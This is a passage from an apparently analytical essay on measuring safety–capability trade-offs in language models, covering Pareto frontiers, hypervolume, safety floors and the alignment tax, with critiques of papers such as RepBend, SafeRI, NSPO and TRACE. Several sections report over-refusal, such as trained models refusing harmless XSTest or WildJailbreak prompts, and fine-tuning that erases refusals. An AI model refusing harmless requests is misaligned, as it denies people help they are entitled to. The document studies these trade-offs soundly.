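| 25.7%, 0.758: just below the lowest scores on the frontier | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

All three choices have some justification. The origin is the simplest. *GTAlign* (2025) uses the lowest scores among all the points it evaluates, so every result depends on the worst competitor. Removing Mistral-Nemo, which 14 models dominate, would raise the lowest GPQA score to 30.4%. That is the score of Llama-3.1-8B, the safest model in the table, so its area would become zero.

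The last row follows a common convention, described in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), of measuring area from a point that is below the frontier's lowest score on each axis by a tenth of the frontier's range on that axis. With two axes, this always gives the most capable model and the safest model the same area, no matter how good either is. Gemini-2.5-Flash dominates 11 models but gets no area because it falls outside the measured region.

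The reference point can also change which developer has the larger area. Measured from the origin, Google's only model in the table, Gemini-2.5-Flash, has an area of 0.423, and Meta's three Llama models have a combined area of 0.411. If the analyst measures safety from 0.24 instead of zero, and still measures accuracy from zero, Meta leads by 0.291 to 0.260.

Changing the units of an axis is less of a problem. Stating accuracy in percent multiplies every area by 100, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that such rescaling doesn't change the order of the sets, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. Nonlinear rescaling can reverse the order. For example, with safety expressed as 1/(1 − s), one of the two reasonable scales from the previous section, and the reference point still at zero safety and zero accuracy, Google has an area of 1.11 and Meta 3.06.

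These problems are smaller when one team compares variants of its own system with fixed axes. Mukherjee and Tanjim report a hypervolume of 0.481 over accuracy, safety and token use for their method, the largest of 15 variants, against 0.362 for an accuracy-only version. That version added no hypervolume of its own, because other variants already covered everything it dominated. Comparing 0.481 with another paper's hypervolume would not be informative in the same way.

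### Floors and vetoes

A third approach is to set a minimum safety score and take the most capable model that meets it. The choice is o3-mini at a floor of 0.77, Llama-3.1-70B at 0.78, Claude-3-Haiku at 0.80 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.85. When no scores tie, each frontier model, including those inside the hull, is the choice at some floor. A floor equal to the model's own safety score works, because any more capable model that met it would dominate the model, and no model dominates a frontier model.

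The argument for floors is that some safety requirements are too important for any amount of capability to make up for breaking them. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that in a weighted sum a high score on one value can hide a critical violation of another. For example, a hypothetical model with 95% on GPQA and a safety score of 0.60 would average 0.775 at equal weights, above o3-mini's 0.771, even though it would meet 40% of the criteria for harmful tasks while o3-mini meets 23%. Bao and colleagues want hard constraints for such cases, or a strict order of priority in which lesser goals count only once the greater ones are met.

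A floor can also rule out every model, which is an advantage over a weighted average, because an average always ranks some model first, even when all of them are unacceptable. With a floor of 0.90, none of the 18 models qualifies, which a buyer with that requirement needs to know.

One difficulty with a floor is that a small difference in scores can decide which model is chosen. Raising the floor from 0.77 to 0.78 replaces o3-mini with the much less capable Llama-3.1-70B. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on AgentHarm's 44 tasks, so 0.01 is less than half of what a single task contributes to the score. Nobody has a principled reason to require 0.78 rather than 0.77. A defender of floors can reply that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that speed limits are useful anyway. I think this reply works best when the threshold comes from outside the comparison, such as from a law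 or a contract, because a buyer who sets the floor after seeing the scores is choosing a model directly rather than ruling out unsafe ones.

More seriously, a floor on an average does not rule out any particular act. A model that met 23% of the criteria on every AgentHarm task would score 0.77, and so would a model that completed ten of the 44 tasks in full and refused the rest. The floor does not protect a buyer who can't tolerate one of those ten. Overman and Bayati's method lets an operator set a budget for safety violations and mathematically guarantees staying within it, but the guarantee also concerns the average, so a few severe violations can fit inside the budget. To rule out a particular behaviour, the buyer has to name it and test for it separately.

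The case for vetoes rests mainly on argument so far. In a pilot with 91 prompts, Bao and colleagues examined how four models handle conflicting values, disagreement and missing information. They did not compare developers who use floors with those who use weights.

### An average presented as a frontier

Safety researchers sometimes report a weighted average and call it a frontier. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced RepBend, a training method that pushes a model's internal activations on unsafe text away from their original values while keeping those on safe text close to theirs. They claim it achieves the "Pareto-frontier" of safety, usability and capability, and summarise performance on that frontier with an equal-weight average of three scores.

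Safety is 100 minus the average success rate of eight kinds of attack. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers, averaged over XSTest and the benign part of a dataset called WildJailbreak. Capability is the average of eight benchmarks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with the over-refusal score in the third column:

| Version of the model | Safety | Harmless prompts answered | Capability | Average |
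|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 88.6 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| Task Arithmetic | 70.3 | 84.4 | 57.4 | 70.7 |
| NPO | 89.4 | 58.8 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| RMU | 89.2 | 74.6 | 54.8 | 72.9 |
| Circuit Breaker, retrained | 91.4 | 86.8 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| Circuit Breaker, public release | 92.0 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 75.9 |
| RepBend | 96.9 | 86.7 | 65.9 | 83.1 |

Five of the seven versions, including RepBend, are on the frontier. The other two, Task Arithmetic and RMU, are dominated by the retrained Circuit Breaker. That model is slightly better than RepBend on the last two scores, so RepBend does not dominate it. But RepBend's higher average is fairly robust to the choice of weights. It stays ahead of the retrained Circuit Breaker as long as safety has more than about 7% of the total weight, assuming the other two scores split the rest equally.

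The average is least informative about NPO, which trains a model away from harmful answers. NPO, Task Arithmetic and RMU have averages within about two points of one another, but they fail in different ways. NPO does very well on safety and capability, raising the original model's safety score by 23 points and lowering its capability score by less than half a point. But its over-refusal score is much worse, because NPO's version answers only 43.2% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 92% for the original. NPO's version is still on the three-score frontier because the only version with higher capability is the original, which is much less safe.

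The three scores also hide detail. The public Circuit Breaker model answers 85.8% of XSTest prompts, the highest share in the table, but only 52.4% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. NPO's attack success rate averages 1.1% when attackers can only send text, the lowest of the six trained versions, but 26.5% when they can also manipulate the model's internals or the start of its answer. The 26.5% figure would matter much more to a company that publishes the model's weights than to one that offers the model only through a chat window.

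Because Yousefpour and colleagues published the separate scores, readers can apply their own weights or floors. A buyer who requires a model to answer at least 80% of harmless prompts on both tests can choose from the original model, Task Arithmetic, the retrained Circuit Breaker and RepBend, the safest of the four. Readers can also check the averages, and three of the eight printed in the corresponding table for Mistral 7B don't match their components. NPO's average should be 72.5 instead of 74.5, and the public Circuit Breaker's should be 77.1 instead of 73.6. The corrections put the public Circuit Breaker ahead of NPO, but RepBend still ranks first.

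## Telling a trade-off from an improvement

RepBend's version of Llama 3 8B was safer than the retrained Circuit Breaker version but slightly less capable. These two points don't show which method is better. Circuit Breaker at a stricter setting might have reached the same scores as RepBend, in which case RepBend would only offer a trade of capability for safety that developers could already make.

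### Movement along a frontier and beyond it

The attainable set contains every pair of safety and capability scores that developers can reach with existing methods, at any setting. Developers move *along* its frontier when they switch to another existing method or setting that trades capability for safety or the reverse. They move *beyond* it when they reach a pair of scores that no earlier method, at any setting, could match or exceed on both axes.

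*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) contains a simple case of movement along a curve, where safety trades off against over-refusal. The method mixes the next-word predictions of a second, more cautious model into those of Llama-3.1-8B, and the operator chooses the second model's weight. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.50 increased the share of harmful requests refused from 38.0% to 91.0%. At 0.50 the system also refused 24.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 6.7%. Raising the weight further to 0.75 didn't improve safety, as the system refused 90.4% of harmful requests.

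### What one before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose a new method takes a model from capability 80 and safety 70 to capability 76 and safety 80. An existing filter can also raise the model's safety to 80. If the filter leaves capability at 78, the new method is worse than the filter. If the filter leaves it at 72, the new method has moved beyond the frontier. An arrow from the model's original scores to its scores under the new method looks the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the arrow alone which case they are seeing.

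The exception is an arrow that points up and to the right, because the new point then dominates the old one and neither score was traded for the other. If the old point was on the frontier, the new pair of scores must lie outside the attainable set, since no attainable pair dominates a frontier point. Dominance proves less if the old point was below the frontier, because better tuning alone could explain the gain. For example, a carelessly tuned filter will score lower on both measures than the same filter with a better threshold, and finding that threshold is useful work but not a new method.

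### Why both methods need several settings

Testing a baseline at one setting shows only one point on its trade-off curve. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, is a common baseline in safety papers. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) varied DPO's β parameter and measured toxicity and perplexity, where lower perplexity means more fluent text. With β at 0.1, toxicity was about 0.24 and perplexity about 10.8. At 0.3, toxicity fell to about 0.12 and perplexity rose to about 13.2. At 0.7, perplexity passed 14 with little further drop in toxicity. Someone who compared a new method only with DPO at 0.1 could report that the method halves toxicity, even if DPO at 0.3 does the same with the same loss of fluency.

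Default settings don't solve this, because a good setting for one task can be a bad one for another. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task while varying how much weight the training gave to safety. A wide range of weights improved the model at writing code with little loss of safety, but only a narrow range did the same for mathematics. A baseline tuned on code and then run on mathematics could look much worse than it is.

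It is hard to judge claims like that of *BSO* (2026), which says that only its training method "shifts the frontier outward". That frontier runs through the results of four other methods, and the claim is true only if none of them could reach BSO's scores at another setting. BSO's own results depend on the size of a safety penalty, which does too little to discourage unsafe answers when it is small and lowers the quality of answers when it is large. The other methods presumably have settings that affect their results as much.

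Varying only the new method is also unfair because ten settings of it have ten chances to dominate the baseline's single point. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) avoided this by searching a similar number of settings for its own method and for the baseline RE-Control. But it then kept only the setting with the highest sum of safety, coherence and diversity for each method. That left one point per method, with the new one much safer and slightly less coherent. Scores for the whole search would have shown whether RE-Control could also gain that much safety for a slight loss of coherence.

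*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) includes curves for both its own method and three existing ones. As a model writes, a classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe, and the new method rejects any next token that brings the estimate below a threshold. The existing methods can use the same classifier in other ways, for example by making safer tokens more likely without ruling any out. The researchers ran all four methods at five settings each, with 500 prompts per setting. They describe their curve for safety against helpfulness as comparable to the others and in some cases better. Their curve for safety against similarity to the original model's answers was clearly the best. Two datasets and five settings aren't exhaustive, but I find this modest result more informative than a large win over a baseline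 tested at only one setting.

The same study illustrates the difference between the two kinds of movement. Its calibration procedure sets the threshold so that the system alters at most a chosen share of the answers that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues note that calibration only helps an operator choose a point on the trade-off curves and does not change the curves themselves.

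Sometimes one setting of the new method is enough to tell an improvement from a trade-off. *TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) studies services that let customers train a model further on their own data. Such training can erase the model's refusals, so the provider repairs the weights afterwards. A model trained by a malicious customer needs a strong repair, but a strong repair damages the models of honest customers. *TRACE* varies the strength of four existing repairs, measuring safety on a malicious customer's model and accuracy on an honest customer's. As the strength of one repair, RESTA, increased, safety rose from 10.5% to 74.4% and accuracy fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

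TRACE prepares its repair in advance by simulating harmful training. At its only setting it reached 99.7% safety and 50.4% accuracy, which equals RESTA's best accuracy and far exceeds its best safety. Because this one point beats RESTA's entire curve, TRACE doesn't need a curve of its own to show an improvement. Li and colleagues also put TRACE's repair into RESTA's procedure and varied the strength again, and the safe end of RESTA's curve moved from 74.4% safety and 6.3% accuracy to 97.8% and 46.3%. However, the comparison would miss a repaired model that refuses harmless questions, because the safety score uses only harmful requests and the accuracy score comes from summarising dialogues.

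### SafeRI and its baselines

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making vision-language models safer. All the models had already had safety training, so the question was whether making them safer still would reduce their capability. One method is LoRA, a small set of extra weights, here trained to turn an answer that is becoming unsafe into a safe one. The always-on version uses these weights for every token, while SafeRI uses them only when the answer seems about to become unsafe. Before each token, a detector estimates that risk from the model's internal state. If the risk exceeds 0.8, SafeRI switches the weights on for the next eight tokens, and restarts the count if the risk exceeds 0.8 again during that time.

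The safety score averages five benchmarks and the general score averages three. The averages for Qwen3.5-9B agree with the separate benchmark results:

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Always-on LoRA | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |

SafeRI dominates only DPO. Its lead on safety is 0.03, a quarter of the standard deviation between training runs with different random seeds (0.12), so the dominance could disappear in a rerun. That would matter little, because SafeRI's general score is 22.7 points higher. DPO is also a weak baseline here, since the always-on LoRA dominates it too.

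The untouched model beats SafeRI by 0.21 on general ability, and the always-on LoRA beats it by 0.53 on safety, so SafeRI dominates neither. The LoRA's lead comes from a single benchmark, MSSBench, which tests whether a model notices that a picture makes a request dangerous. On the other four safety benchmarks, SafeRI averages 96.9 to the LoRA's 95.2, so without MSSBench it would dominate the LoRA.

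An operator who sent a random 81% of requests to the always-on LoRA and the rest to the untouched model would match SafeRI's safety score, but with a general score of 61.8. SafeRI's general score is 5.8 points higher, which is the case for calling it an improvement rather than a trade-off. Using the extra weights when the detector flags a risk is therefore much better than using them at random.

Other settings of the baselines might have done as well. Ma and colleagues tested the always-on LoRA and DPO at one setting each, and they don't report DPO's settings. An obvious alternative is to keep the extra weights always on but scale them down, much as RESTA scales its repair. Perhaps a LoRA at half strength would keep most of the safety gain and lose only two or three points of general score, but it might also do no better than the mixing line. DPO lost 22.9 points of general score for a safety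 gain of 2.3, which suggests to me that a gentler version would have been a fairer baseline.

Ma and colleagues did vary SafeRI's own settings. The main version keeps the extra weights on for eight tokens and places them in the five middle layers of the network. Each row below changes one of these choices:

| Setting of SafeRI | Safety | General | Compared with the untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
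| On for 4 tokens | 88.84 | 65.00 | incomparable |
| On for 12 tokens | 86.54 | 67.07 | worse on both scores |
| First five layers | 88.27 | 68.22 | better on both scores |
| Last five layers | 88.88 | 67.73 | incomparable |

Depending on the setting, SafeRI dominates the untouched model, loses to it on both scores, or does neither. The main version, with eight tokens, also dominates the versions with four and twelve, which is plainly a result of tuning within one method. With the weights in the first five layers, SafeRI counts as an improvement on the untouched model, but its lead of 0.37 in general score is smaller than the main version's standard deviation between seeds (0.59).

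The risk threshold would have been the most informative setting to vary. At a threshold of 1, the extra weights never turn on, so the model is the untouched one. At 0, they turn on after the first token and stay on, so the model is practically the always-on LoRA. The untouched model, the main version and the LoRA are thus three points on one curve. Ma and colleagues tried five thresholds but report only an average of four safety benchmarks and one general one. This average was 1.17 points below the untouched model's at a threshold of 0 and 1.46 points above it at 0.8. A reader can't draw the curve from the average because it combines the two axes.

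Results on the other base models are less favourable to SafeRI than those on Qwen3.5-9B, with one exception:

| Base model | Change in safety | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.32 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.71 | −1.47 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | +0.78 | −0.52 |

SafeRI dominates the untouched model only on Qwen3.5-2B, and the gain in general score there comes from MMBench alone, which rose by 9.0 points while MM-Vet fell by 4.6 and BLINK by 0.9. On Llama3.2-Vision-11B, the untouched model, SafeRI, the always-on LoRA and DPO are all on the frontier, in order of rising safety and falling general score. SafeRI is above the mixing line between the untouched model and the LoRA, but by only about 1.1 points.

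### Newly attainable outcomes

Two methods with several settings each can be hard to rank, because each may win in a different part of the plot. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, define what a new method adds without requiring it to win everywhere. Their newly attainable outcomes are the results of the new method that no result of the old one equals or beats on every score. With capability c and safety s:

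newly attainable = all pairs (c, s) of the new method for which the old method has no pair (c′, s′) with c′ ≥ c and s′ ≥ s

A single such pair shows that the new method can do something the old one couldn't, at least at the settings that somebody tried. The definition also works in reverse. Swapping the two methods gives the outcomes that developers would lose if they abandoned the old one. Two invented methods show how both can happen at once:

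| Setting | Old method: capability, safety | New method: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80, 70 | 80, 76 |
| Medium | 70, 80 | 72, 84 |
| Strict | 60, 90 | 50, 88 |

The new method's mild and medium settings achieve results that the old method couldn't. Its strict setting doesn't, because the old method's strict setting is better on both scores, and no setting of the new method matches it. The two frontiers cross, so a buyer who can accept a safety score of 84 or less does at least as well with the new method, while one who needs a higher score is better off with the old one. If the developers had compared the methods only at their strict settings, they would have rejected a useful method.

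Zhao and colleagues met this problem in a study of crowds. They simulated about 12,000 people leaving a stadium after a graduation ceremony, and scored each version by its errors in the number of people present over time, their locations and their walking directions. The first version sent everyone to the nearest exit. The second let a language model choose where people went, and its lowest error in direction was 0.82, against 1.15 for the first. Of its 16 settings, 15 produced outcomes that the first version could not attain. But when the two versions were compared at the same settings, the second had a larger error in numbers in 15 of 16 cases and in location in 12. Someone looking only at these matched settings might have dropped the language model. Zhao and colleagues instead added a way for people to gather and linger, which reduced the errors in numbers and location and kept part of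 the gain in direction.

They also ran the first version at 512 settings, which makes the 15 new outcomes more convincing. Trying more settings can only add to the results a method is known to reach, so if a new method with few settings gets past a baseline with many, the comparison is fair to the baseline. A new method that falls short with few settings may just need more of them. Safety papers often have the opposite imbalance, with many settings for the new method and one for each baseline.

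### Two training methods with crossing frontiers

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) plots separate frontiers for two ways of changing a model's values, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the desired answers. The goal in both cases was to make Qwen3-4B give less weight to power, one of the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. Chen and Shen saved six checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) for each method, so the amount of training is the setting that varies.

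The first axis is the gain, the average change in the model's judgments about the target value. The second, nVAT, measures side effects on the whole set of values. To compute it, Chen and Shen record how the score for each value changes in every test situation, correlate these changes for every pair of values, and combine the correlations into one number. A lower nVAT means the values changed more independently. Neither axis measures general capability, so a model could score well on both and still have lost its ability to do arithmetic. nVAT also gets worse when values change together, even if the joint change is welcome.

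These checkpoints form the two frontiers:

| Method and training step | Gain | nVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| DPO, 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| DPO, 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| DPO, 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 |

Each method reaches outcomes that the other doesn't. Five of the six DPO checkpoints have gains above 0.10, while no supervised fine-tuning checkpoint exceeds 0.029. Three supervised fine-tuning checkpoints have a lower nVAT than any DPO checkpoint. The two frontiers cross, and combining them removes only DPO's earliest checkpoint, because supervised fine-tuning at step 120 is better on both axes.

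Supervised fine-tuning has few side effects here largely because it hardly changed the target value, and at step 280 the gain was slightly negative. I would not read this as a real choice between two good options. In Chen and Shen's own figures for power, DPO has the higher average gain, 0.093 against −0.011, although they write that supervised fine-tuning attains the higher gain. The order reverses when the target is stimulation, the value placed on novelty and excitement, where supervised fine-tuning averages 0.253 and DPO 0.081, with almost the same nVAT.

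## The alignment tax as a curve

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. Most papers report it as one number, which describes one setting of one intervention on one model. Measuring a method's alignment tax fairly requires testing the method at several settings, as does comparing it fairly with another method.

### From a number to a curve

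For a single setting, the definitions are:

safety gain = safety after − safety before

alignment tax = capability before − capability after

The tax is negative if capability rises. An alignment-tax curve plots the tax against the safety gain over the settings of one intervention. Dominated settings drop out, so the curve shows the smallest tax at which the intervention reaches each level of safety. An invented filter might have these results:

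| Setting | Capability | Safety | Safety gain | Tax | Extra tax per extra point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | |
| Mild | 79 | 80 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 76 | 88 | 18 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Strict | 60 | 92 | 22 | 20 | 4.0 |

A developer would report a tax of 1 after testing only the mild setting, or 20 after testing only the strict one. Both numbers are correct, but neither shows that the curve is 40 times as steep at the strict end as at the mild end. A single number also omits the starting point. If the model already ran with the medium filter, moving to the strict one would lower capability by 16 points and raise safety by four.

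A single capability score also hides which ability declined. If the medium setting left exam accuracy unchanged but lowered the coding score by eight points, the average of the two would fall by four. The reported tax would be half the loss a programmer experienced, while a history student would experience no loss.

Definitions of the alignment tax differ in how they treat performance gains. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, or zero if performance holds steady or rises. This floor discards gains and can make noise look like a tax. Suppose safety training has no real effect, and chance moves the benchmark score up or down by one point equally often. Over many experiments, the tax would average zero without the floor and half a point with it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language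 Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but experiments should determine whether that loss is inevitable.

Some writers include money, research effort or computing time in the tax. These need their own axes, as does the "monitorability tax", the extra computing that keeps a model's reasoning easy to monitor.

### Early results from 2021 and 2022

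Askell and colleagues published the first study of the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study found no significant tax, but Askell and colleagues had aligned their model with a prompt instead of retraining it.

Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax in 2022 when they developed InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Later papers differ on how large the tax was. Lin and colleagues call it significant, while Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, quotes the phrase "minimal regressions".

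Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that the effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on model size. In a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, they report that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness improved the capabilities of their large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters showed an alignment tax. This result comes from one training recipe and one generation of models, so it may not hold for every larger model. Experiments from 2025 found large losses in models with 32 billion parameters.

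### Averaging weights before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues traced whole curves for a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained it to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of a simple form of RLHF on it. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and they trained the language model on the chosen answers.

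The measure of alignment was the reward, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is not purely a safety score. Separate tests measured capability in reading comprehension, translation and common-sense question answering. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, so stopping the training early would have produced a negative tax on that ability and a positive tax on the other two.

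To reduce the losses, Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

α runs from 0, the original model, to 1, the fully trained one. Because the averaging happens after training, an operator can trace the curve without training a new model for each value of α. Each value gives a single model with blended weights, so its scores need not lie on the mixing line.

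Lin and colleagues also tested the rival methods at several settings. They stopped training after two, four, six or eight rounds, tried five strengths of each of two penalties on changing the weights, and varied several other methods. Weight averaging had a better frontier than nearly all of them. The main exception was replay, which mixes some of the original training data into RLHF. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on the other two abilities, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. Which method has the lower tax therefore depends on which capability is plotted.

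Lin and colleagues then gave the early, middle and late layers of the network different values of α. They had noticed that averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, perhaps because both kinds of task rely on the same basic features of language. They tested the refined method on Zephyr-7B-β, a released model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23 and common sense from 66.34 to 66.55.

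The averaged version dominates the released one on all four scores, so part of Zephyr's alignment tax, whatever its size, was avoidable. These figures don't show how much tax remained, because the comparison doesn't include Zephyr before its DPO training. Lin and colleagues write that their method does not eliminate the tax.

### Safety training for reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. All three were built from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model. The researchers trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, using either of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the working is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", while in SafeChain the model reasons at length before it refuses.

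These are the results for s1.1-32B. The safety score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that did not get a harmful answer, and the average covers the three capability benchmarks, two of which are mathematics tests:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 83.3 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 39.6 |
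| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 69.2 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 99.2 |

The alignment tax is 7.1 capability points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal, but DirectRefusal also improved safety by twice as much. For each point of safety gained, SafeChain lost 0.24 points of capability and DirectRefusal lost 0.52. SafeChain is 8.3 capability points above the mixing line between the reasoning model without safety training and the DirectRefusal version.

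DirectRefusal did no better than undoing the reasoning training. Going back from s1.1-32B to Qwen-32B-instruct would also have lost 0.52 points of capability for each point of safety gained. Qwen-32B-instruct lies almost exactly on the mixing line, with an average of 40.76 where the line is at 40.74. DirectRefusal's tax also depends on the starting point, and would be only 8.3 points if measured from Qwen-32B-instruct.

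The two datasets also lowered scores most on different tests. Training on SafeChain caused the largest drop on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the model solved nine instead of twelve. Training on DirectRefusal caused the largest drop on MATH500, where the model scored below even the older chat model. A plausible explanation is that the habit of thinking in one short sentence spread to questions that needed long working. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation or check whether the models had begun to refuse harmless questions.

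On GPQA, which all three reasoning models took, the tax varied widely:

| Reasoning model | SafeChain: safety gain | SafeChain: tax | DirectRefusal: safety gain | DirectRefusal: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 29.6 | 7.1 | 59.6 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek32B | 8.6 | 1.0 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| LIMO32B | −1.0 | 8.1 | 28.3 | 14.6 |

With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost capability without gaining safety. Its safety score also fell, though only by ten of 1,000 prompts. DeepSeek32B's tax of one point is also within the noise, since the percentages fit a test of 198 questions, where one point is about two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain suited DeepSeek32B because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. But the safety gain was also small, so the tax may be low because SafeChain had little effect on the model.

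Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They kept the learning rate and the number of passes fixed, so each dataset contributes only one point per model. A shorter run of DirectRefusal might have kept much of the safety with far less loss of capability. They also note that reinforcement learning might give different results from their supervised training. It is also not settled that short reasoning caused the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites later work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

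### Keeping safety updates away from general abilities

Instead of repairing a loss afterwards, developers can restrict which changes safety training may make. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called NSPO. Each layer of a network multiplies incoming activations by a matrix of weights W. Let K hold the activations that ordinary text produces, and let D be the change that safety training makes to W. If D × K = 0, then:

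(W + D) × K = W × K + D × K = W × K

NSPO estimates K, a layer's activations, from 1,000 samples of general, mathematical and programming text. At each step of reinforcement learning, it removes the part of the safety update that would affect those activations. In theory, this keeps the layer's output on the sampled text exactly the same, though the guarantee doesn't extend to other text. In practice, the guarantee is approximate even for the sampled text, because NSPO treats directions that the text uses very little as if it never used them.

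Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with other methods on two base models, using seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. The table below averages each group of seven, with attack success rates converted to safety scores:

| Method | Llama3-8B: safety gain | Llama3-8B: tax | Qwen2.5-7B: safety gain | Qwen2.5-7B: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on safety labels | 3.44 | 4.73 | −0.62 | 0.35 |
| W-DOOR | 1.40 | 2.82 | 6.94 | 16.42 |
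| BFPO | 1.05 | −0.60 | 2.71 | −0.28 |
| NSPO | 4.61 | 0.56 | 7.48 | −0.24 |

NSPO has the largest safety gain on both models, with almost no average loss of capability. BFPO's tax is slightly lower, but its safety gain is much smaller. BFPO also used a mixture of safety and general data for training, whereas NSPO used only safety data. The negative taxes are well under a point, too small to be evidence that safety training makes a model more capable.

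W-DOOR's tax is nearly six times as large on Qwen as on Llama, and almost all of the tax on Qwen comes from lower scores in mathematics and instruction following. Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.80% to 37.15% on MATH, but by only 1.46 points on MMLU. A paper that used MMLU as its only capability score would therefore have reported a small tax.

NSPO also causes a smaller loss that its average does not show. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 96.15% to 93.23% with NSPO, while its scores on grade-school mathematics and programming rose slightly.

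NSPO also has settings that move it along a curve. Niu and colleagues found that estimating K from more text preserved capability better but reduced safety, because it left fewer directions in which the safety update could move. Loosening the threshold for ignoring a direction had the opposite effect. Without the projection, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but much less capable. A common penalty for drifting from the original model preserved capability but lost much of the safety. They tried this penalty at only one strength, so its curve has two known points, and a weaker penalty might have come closer to NSPO.

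### One steering method on three base models

The tax can vary with the base model even when the intervention involves no retraining. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) reduced unsafe output by steering, or adding a vector to a model's internal state as it processes a request. They defined 20 safety principles, on topics such as physical harm and privacy. For each principle, they averaged the internal states from safe examples and from unsafe ones, and took the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. The method adds a principle's direction only when the current state is closer to the unsafe average.

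They tried the method on three reasoning models with two sets of about 2,000 prompts. The first set came from the same sources as the examples behind the directions, and the second from new sources:

| Base model | Unsafe answers, same sources | Unsafe answers, new sources | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 587 → 489 | 425 → 342 | mathematics held up, harder reasoning fell more |
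| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 360 → 203 | 632 → 348 | kept 97.7% of its accuracy |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 212 → 161 | 314 → 163 | larger loss than the other 7B model |

The 7B DeepSeek model lost 2.3% of its accuracy and gave about 44% fewer unsafe answers, while MiMo, a model of the same size, lost more accuracy for a reduction of 24% on one set and 48% on the other. SafeRI's alignment tax also varied with the base model. The tax measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate of the tax on another.

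In a smaller test, steering worked best at a strength of 2.0, where the unsafe rate fell from 60% to 15% for the 1.5B model and from 80% to 40% for the 7B model. Weaker steering did little, and at 2.5 some of the safety gain disappeared. If stronger steering also reduces capability, 2.0 dominates 2.5, and the curve ends at 2.0. Li and colleagues measured only safety in this test, so they don't give a full curve.

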